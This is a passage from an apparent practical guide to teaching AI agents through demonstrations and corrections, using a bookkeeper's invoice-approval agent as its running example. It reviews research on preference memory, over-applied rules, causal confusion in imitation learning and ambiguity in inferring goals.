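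Sixteen people then wrote four sample emails each and judged new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent with the samples in its prompt and 46.9 per cent with prompts the participants had written. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it, so many of the samples were corrections of its output. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and DITTO's advantage over prompting may be smaller with current models. DITTO got worse after more than six cycles, probably because it began to fit the few samples too closely.

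Another problem with training on edits is that people often fix only some of what is wrong. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on at least 10,000 simulated edits for each task. Training it to imitate the edited text reduced later editing of summaries by 43 per cent when the simulated user had fixed everything, but hardly at all when the user had fixed only part of each draft. Training it only to prefer the edited text to the draft reduced editing slightly with partial edits but increased it with complete ones. Combining the two methods reduced editing by 78 per cent with complete edits and 62 per cent with partial ones, though for emails, training on preferences alone worked better than the combination. A partly corrected email is therefore a poor example to put in a prompt, even though it is better than the draft.

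### Why a saved correction may change nothing

By 2026, many agents could keep notes between conversations, but a correction in the notes often had no effect. One reason is that the agent didn't see the correction when it applied. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents learned a simulated user's wishes, such as when to ask before acting. Three memory systems searched their records for material relevant to each request. They gave the agent an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. They mostly retrieved what earlier tasks had been about, and agents using them did no better than agents without memory.

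An agent can also see a correction and ignore it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that one person had made to coding agents and tested six models on similar tasks:

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
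| The relevant rules with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

The TellOnce system turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Where possible, it also creates a check and tests it on made-up cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. If the agent's work later fails the check, the system sends the work back for revision. On one set of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 per cent of responses violated a preference without memory, compared with 55.5 per cent when the agent received relevant rules as text and 39.2 per cent with the full system. The users were simulated, and the agent's success at the tasks themselves hardly changed.

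The wording of a saved correction matters too. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) found that agents complied with corrections 55 per cent of the time when given excerpts from old conversations. Compliance rose to 95 per cent when a model rewrote the corrections as direct commands and the system supplied each one just before the agent needed it. The same team built the system and the test, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of wording and timing. Adding a reason to each command didn't improve compliance and sometimes lowered it, because the agent used the reason to decide that the command didn't apply. The bookkeeper may still want to keep the reason in a note to help people decide later whether the rule is out of date.

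### Applying a correction too widely

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and follow a correction where it doesn't belong. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pairs of situations with the same user preference and the same request. The preference was relevant in only one situation of each pair, but the models applied it in both 71 to 92 per cent of the time. No model handled both situations properly in more than 18.3 per cent of pairs.

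In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from the ordinary urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the ordinary coffee when given four options, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Models can therefore recognise an exception and still fail to act on it.

Notes in a file can spread a preference in the same way. In Li and colleagues' tests, such a file raised the share of correct choices from 49.6 to 59.2 per cent. But when the user wanted different behaviour at work and at home, agents with the file got both right only 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for agents without memory. One user asked the agent, in a personal conversation, to handle one task at a time. The agent saved this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the user wanted related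 tasks organised together. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found that memory made models bring up irrelevant personal details, and that more elaborate memory systems tended to be worse. Still, participants in the user study for *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found an agent more effective when it remembered their preferences.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with feedback such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. Their training method used requests where the feedback applied, similar requests where it didn't, and unrelated ones. It reduced overuse of the feedback by 30 per cent. The bookkeeper can test a saved rule with the same three kinds of request. Suppose the rule is to leave out an invoice's purpose when asking the manager for approval. The agent should leave the purpose out of the next approval request, but it should still answer if the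 manager asks what Ostrow's invoice was for. The daily report shouldn't change.

### Where to put a correction

The bookkeeper's edit could affect only the email in hand, or it could go into one of three more lasting places:

| Place | When it suits | How it can fail | How to inspect and undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This email only | The reason won't recur | The agent repeats the mistake | Check that the agent saved nothing |
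| Skill file | The rule belongs to one job | The agent doesn't open the file, or the new rule conflicts with an old step | Read the file and restore an earlier copy |
| Preference memory | The preference applies to several jobs | The agent doesn't retrieve it, or applies it too widely | Read the entry, then edit or delete it |
| Model's weights | Many samples share a style that is hard to describe | The model copies the samples too closely, or other outputs change | Compare outputs and return to the earlier model |

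A correction should at first apply only to the current task, unless there is reason to think it will matter again. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that responds to a correction by adding, changing or deleting an entry, or by doing nothing. The system doesn't store corrections that concern only the current task, so a remark about one lunch shouldn't become a permanent rule.

What to correct also depends on what caused the mistake. *Bian Que* (2026) describes an agent for running online services. If the agent looked in the wrong place or reasoned badly, a skill is changed, but if the stored information was wrong, that information is corrected instead. If the bookkeeper's agent forwards a small invoice from Deane because someone deleted Deane from the supplier list, the bookkeeper should add Deane back to the list and leave the skill unchanged.

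When the skill itself is at fault, *MMG2Skill* (2026) recommends rewriting the faulty step instead of adding a warning after it, and adding a step only if an action is missing. The bookkeeper could change "Forward the invoice to the manager" to "Forward the invoice to the manager with one sentence asking for approval". A new recording can also update a skill, but editing the text is easier for a change this small.

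For a preference memory, *HabitusMem* (2026) uses a format that separates what the agent believes from its evidence. An entry for the Ostrow edit might be:

```
Claim: leave out what an invoice is for
Evidence: the bookkeeper deleted it from the Ostrow email, 2 March
Scope: emails asking the manager for approval
Status: unconfirmed, one edit
```

The bookkeeper can read this entry, see that the rule is based on a single edit, and correct its scope. Nobody can read or delete a preference stored in a model's weights this way, and people who use an agent through an ordinary app generally can't train its model.

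### When stored preferences conflict

A newer correction should replace an older one only if both apply to the same cases. If the manager raises the approval limit to $1,500, that should replace the old limit of $1,000. If the manager asks for explanations for catering invoices only, the rule to leave explanations out should stay, with an exception for those invoices. For this reason, TellOnce compares each new correction with its existing rules and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

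Agents often miss such changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents with a notes file made the right choice both before and after a preference changed in only 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for agents without memory. The same rule may also be stored in several places. If a bookkeeper mentions the new limit in conversation, the agent may save $1,500 in its memory while the skill file still has $1,000. It is safer to keep the limit only in the skill file and change it there.

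Conflicts between people need a different solution. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system follows the preference of whoever is using the agent. If that person has expressed none, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies neither rule. That works for the layout of a report but not for an approval limit, because a bookkeeper could raise the limit just by correcting the agent, even though only the manager has that authority. The skill file should therefore name the person who may change the limit.

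A saved correction can still affect an agent's work after the user retracts it in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested this with claims that two agents had saved in their notes. Retracting a claim in conversation lowered the failure rate on related follow-up tasks from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent for one agent and from 37.9 to 35.1 per cent for the other. Telling the agents to edit their notes lowered it further, to 30.3 and 31.6 per cent, but about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. The bookkeeper should therefore open the notes to check that the entry is gone, then repeat the task in a new conversation. In the old one, the agent can still see the retraction and may behave correctly only for that reason.

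## How examples mislead, and how to notice

A correction fixes one result, but if the agent has misread the examples, it may make the same kind of mistake again. Suppose it wrongly files a $185 invoice from a florist the firm has never paid. It may have learned to look at the wrong feature of an invoice, copied what the bookkeeper did with a similar one, or followed an instruction that went out of date last month. Another example with a new supplier might help with the first problem but probably not the last, so the bookkeeper has to find the cause before fixing it.

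### Two features that always occur together

Most of the firm's regular suppliers print its account number on their invoices, while new suppliers usually haven't given it one yet. In an ordinary week, the invoices without an account number may be exactly the ones from new suppliers, so an agent could learn to look for either feature. An agent that learned the wrong one would make no mistakes until a new supplier, such as a florist, gave the firm an account number with the firm's first order.

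*CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar problem for a robot learning to make coffee. If the cup stands next to a bowl in every demonstration, the robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl. It can then grasp the cup every time during training and still fail once someone puts the bowl away.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which feature a language model uses when its examples fit more than one rule. They gave GPT-3 16 labelled reviews. Those labelled 1 were positive reviews of films and those labelled 0 were negative reviews of restaurants, so the label could refer to the opinion or to the subject. The test reviews, such as positive reviews of restaurants, would get different labels under the two rules. GPT-3 strongly favoured labelling by opinion, so these examples would not work for someone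 who wanted to sort reviews by subject.

The researchers then tried to steer a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions towards less usual features, such as the length of a text. These are averages over several tasks, and 50 per cent would mean no preference for either feature:

| What the researchers changed | Answers that followed the intended feature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% |
| Half the examples now contradicted the other feature | 51.6% |
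| An instruction named the feature | 54.7% |
| Labels such as "short" and "long" replaced 0 and 1 | 54.9% |
| A reason followed each example | 64.3% |

One contradicting example permanently removes a rule from a version space, but here eight contradicting examples only brought the model to about even odds. Giving reasons worked best on average, but no method worked reliably for every feature.

Unclear examples still cause problems for models much newer than GPT-3. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models with two, four or eight examples that either fitted several rules or pointed clearly to one. Accuracy was higher with the clear examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. In a small example from *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), the pair "let: let" could mean "give the past tense" or "repeat the word", while "make: made" rules out repetition.

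To check for this problem, the bookkeeper can change only the account number on an invoice the agent handled correctly. If the decision changes, the agent was relying on the number. The altered invoice, with a short reason such as "new supplier, even though there is an account number", then makes a good new example.

### A by-product of the action

Some misleading features appear in a demonstration only because of what the demonstrator did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from video of a human driver. The video shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that brakes when the light is on will match the recorded driving almost perfectly. When the program drives, however, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.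 A program that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

To test this, they trained programs to play video games with the player's previous move shown as a number on the screen. In Pong, the number helped the program predict an expert's moves in recordings it hadn't seen, but the program scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment that compared a program given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The program given the path predicted human driving better, but it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. When extra information improves a program's match with the recordings but worsens its performance at the task, that is a strong sign of causal confusion.

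The bookkeeper's agent can have the same problem if the email program marks each forwarded message with a small arrow. If the bookkeeper supplies last month's inbox as examples, every invoice that went to the manager has an arrow. An agent could reproduce all of last month's decisions from the arrows and then forward nothing tomorrow, because new emails don't have arrows yet. The bookkeeper wouldn't see this in a trial on the old inbox, and so has to test with copies of the emails as they were before anyone dealt with them.

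To fix this, De Haan and colleagues find out which inputs the decision really depends on. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so they train one network that works with any of them. They run it with different inputs switched off, score each run, and estimate how much each input helps. In two simple control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs. They also tried asking the expert about situations where the choice of inputs changed the network's decision most, which helped in the same two tasks but not in the video games.

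Later researchers found several versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with programs that see their own history and learn to repeat their last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions driving programs that learn from the car's speed that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the 2026 paper, each version has needed its own fix or a costly return to the expert, and the problem remains "a standing hazard". Some researchers blame such failures on programs drifting into situations that the recordings don't cover, but the 2026 paper treats the hazard as real under either explanation.

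Most of this evidence comes from programs trained only to imitate. A language model's training text includes enough about cars to connect braking with the brake light, so the model may avoid the crudest mistakes. But *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which an agent takes the action its surroundings suggest without checking it against the task. An agent holding a book next to a shelf may put the book on the shelf when the instruction was to put it on the desk. The paper's training method compares the model's responses to the same situation under two similar tasks. The bookkeeper can make a similar comparison by keeping the same pile and changing the instruction to "enter these invoices but don't forward any".

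### A reason that never appeared

In one recording, the bookkeeper files a $1,300 invoice from Northgate and a minute later forwards another for the same amount. The manager had already approved the first by phone. If the two invoices look alike on screen, no sensible rule based on the screen can explain both decisions, however many recordings the bookkeeper makes.

*UI-Mate* notes that an agent may settle an unstated detail differently each time, and so succeed at a request once and fail at it later. An average success rate hides this, because 50 per cent could come from an agent that always gets the same half of its tasks right or from one that gets every task right half the time. Running the agent on the same pile several times shows which it is. Consistent results don't prove that the agent knows the reason, though, because it could make the same wrong guess every time, such as that Northgate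 never needs approval.

Recording more about the demonstrator can help a little. *GABRIL* (2025) uses the demonstrator's gaze during training to make a program rely less on irrelevant parts of the image. The bookkeeper's gaze data might show a glance at Northgate's name but not the phone call, so the bookkeeper has to mention the call and, if such calls are common, keep a list of invoices approved by phone that the agent can read.

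### Details copied from the example

An agent can also pick up incidental details from an example. Recorded coordinates and colours spoiled two of the Google Slides tasks that Xing and colleagues tested. GPT-3 favoured labels that came last in a prompt.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured copying in agents that store their past work and receive the most similar cases as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. The researchers compared three ways to manage the store, using GPT-4o mini:

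| Agent's job | Fixed set of examples | Keep all past work | Keep only work that passes a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Predicting a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Agents that kept everything had the most examples and the lowest success rates, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strict check, which compared each result with the known answer, stood in for a careful person. The bookkeeper should therefore check finished work before the agent uses it as an example.

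Errors can also survive in rules that an agent writes for itself. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent may draw a faulty rule from past work, follow it, and then draw the same rule from the new work. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the runs it influenced. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7 per cent of simulated household tasks when it wrote fresh guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards, but 26.7 per cent when it stored its guidance. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. No person had checked the stored rules, so the results aren't evidence against a skill file that the bookkeeper has reviewed. But after correcting such a file, the bookkeeper should also delete examples that the agent produced under the old version.

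Training can create similar habits. *Align While Search* (2025) tested agents that had to find objects in homes with different layouts. Even after the agents were trained on expert searches, more than half of their failures occurred in searches that resembled the training ones, which suggests that they weren't adapting to what they found.

Following an example closely helps when the example fits. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), choosing demonstrations to suit each task, instead of always using the same one, improved reliability by 20.8 points over repeated runs and by 23.2 points over variations of a task. Each full demonstration added about 100,000 tokens to a task, while short relevant excerpts also helped and added almost none.

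A test can distinguish copying from rule-following only if it includes a case where copying the closest example gives the wrong answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does this with invented words. A prompt defines endings for four features and shows three of the four combinations, and the task is to produce the fourth. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

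A second invoice from Ostrow Catering can provide the same test. Suppose Ostrow sends another $240 invoice in April, after the firm has paid the first. The skill file's example shows a $240 Ostrow invoice going to the manager, but Ostrow is no longer a new supplier, so the agent should file this one.

### Only the smooth case

People usually record a task on a day when it goes well. A recording of a bookkeeper processing invoices then includes no credit note, no missing attachment, and no moment when the bookkeeper stops to ask the manager. It may not even show where the job ends. If the bookkeeper stops after four invoices, the folder could be empty or it could be time for lunch.

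An agent may respond to such gaps by stretching the rule it has. If an employee submits a $60 expense claim, the agent might search for the employee in the supplier list, find nothing, and forward the claim as an invoice from a new supplier. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of mistake. The model sees examples that follow an artificial rule, then gets a question to which the ordinary rule applies. The score is

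ordinary answers / (ordinary answers + answers that follow the examples)

The bookkeeper could adapt this by giving the agent 20 documents that aren't supplier invoices. If it correctly sets 12 aside, treats six as invoices and does something else with two, its score is 12/18, or 67 per cent, because the last two aren't counted.

In daily use, the warning sign is that the agent never asks questions. If it processes months of invoices without asking any, it has probably been guessing about some of them. The skill file should specify which documents the job covers, when to stop, and when to ask, and one example should show the agent stopping.

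Failed runs can also supply exceptions that the other examples lack. Wang and colleagues, whose agents wrote fresh guidance for each task, used a program to select how past work would be used. It selected drawing lessons from failures on 14 to 29 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. If an agent once entered a credit note as a bill, that run, together with the correct treatment, is a better guide to credit notes than another recording without mistakes.

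### A change since the recording

An example can be right when someone records it and wrong a month later. Interface changes are often easy to notice, because the agent can't find a button and stops, but policy changes are harder to spot. If the manager raises the limit to $1,500 and nobody edits the skill file, the agent will keep forwarding invoices for $1,200, and a validator with the old limit will approve its work.

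The level of detail in a recorded demonstration is a compromise. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains that a very concrete record can fail when the application changes slightly, while a very abstract one leaves the agent to fill in details that it may get wrong. The paper's system stores several levels of detail and uses the most suitable one, with checks during the run. In the invoice job, "find the supplier in the accounting software" would still work after a redesign, and the exact menu names could follow as a hint.

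Xiong and colleagues also tested deleting any example that an agent had used more than a set number of times with poor average results. With the strict check, this raised success from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks. But when a language model judged the results instead, success on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, probably because the judge's mistakes led the system to delete good examples. A person should therefore confirm that an example is out of date before removing it.

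If good work suddenly turns bad, the bookkeeper can compare the date with those of software updates and changes to the firm's rules, then edit the affected step and repeat the acceptance test.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Even a complete and current recording shows only what the person did, and the agent still has to infer what the person was trying to achieve. Researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, with higher numbers for better actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if the person always acts perfectly. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. The paper suggested choosing a reward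 function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

People also make mistakes, which adds a second unknown. Suppose the bookkeeper files a $1,150 invoice from Kerr Cleaning. This could be a slip or a deliberate exception for Kerr. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what the person wants into actions, with any errors included. If π is the person's behaviour, an explanation fits whenever p(R) = π. All of these explanations would fit the bookkeeper:

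| What the bookkeeper wants | How the bookkeeper chooses actions |
|---|---|
| The manager to see the right invoices | Sensibly, with occasional slips |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |
| To perform exactly the actions in the recording | Perfectly |
| The manager not to see the right invoices | By doing what would suit someone with the opposite goal |

The last three are absurd, but the recording doesn't rule them out. More recordings wouldn't either, since all four explanations predict the same actions. Nor does it help to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. The second and third need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is about as simple as the first because it only reverses both parts:

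(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Here −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when and how people make mistakes.

To get further, a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong. A common one is that people choose better actions more often:

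P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

A learner can allow for a demonstrator's occasional slips but not for repeated ones. If a bookkeeper always overlooks the limit on Kerr's invoices, the learner will conclude that Kerr is exempt.

Varied situations can help once a learner has such an assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use a related model of choice to show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different weights on the future, can determine the reward. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the result depends on assuming how the person chooses. Learners can also be misled when they learn from people's comparisons of results. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which learners still confused the causes of a good result with features that merely accompanied it, even after many comparisons.

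For office work, language is usually the easiest solution. The bookkeeper can say "that was a slip", and the agent only has to assume that the bookkeeper means it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and take this as evidence of shared normative assumptions. Language models have probably picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, so an agent is unlikely to conclude that the bookkeeper wants to hide invoices from the manager. It may still not know whether Kerr's invoice was a slip or an exception, in which case it should ask.

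### Working back from the symptom

Different causes can produce the same mistake, so it makes sense to start with the quickest checks, such as whether the manager has changed the limit. The table gives the most likely cause of each symptom and what to do next:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right until two features that used to occur together separate | It learned the wrong feature | Change one feature at a time, then add a separating example with a reason |
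| The agent reproduces old decisions but fails on new cases | It relied on a by-product of the person's actions | Remove marks left by earlier work and test again |
| Results vary between runs, or the recording treats identical-looking cases differently | The reason never appeared on the screen | Ask the person, and put the missing fact where the agent can read it |
| Old names, amounts or unnecessary steps appear in new work | It copied details of the example | Turn values into parameters, remove detours, and test a near-copy that needs a different action |
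| The agent never asks a question, or applies the rule to other kinds of document | The examples contain no exceptions or stopping points | Write down the limits of the job and add an example of stopping |
| Good work turns bad from a certain date | The interface or the policy has changed | Update the affected step and the validator, then repeat the acceptance test |
| The agent repeats a person's slip, or "fixes" a deliberate choice | The behaviour fits more than one goal | Ask what the person was trying to achieve |
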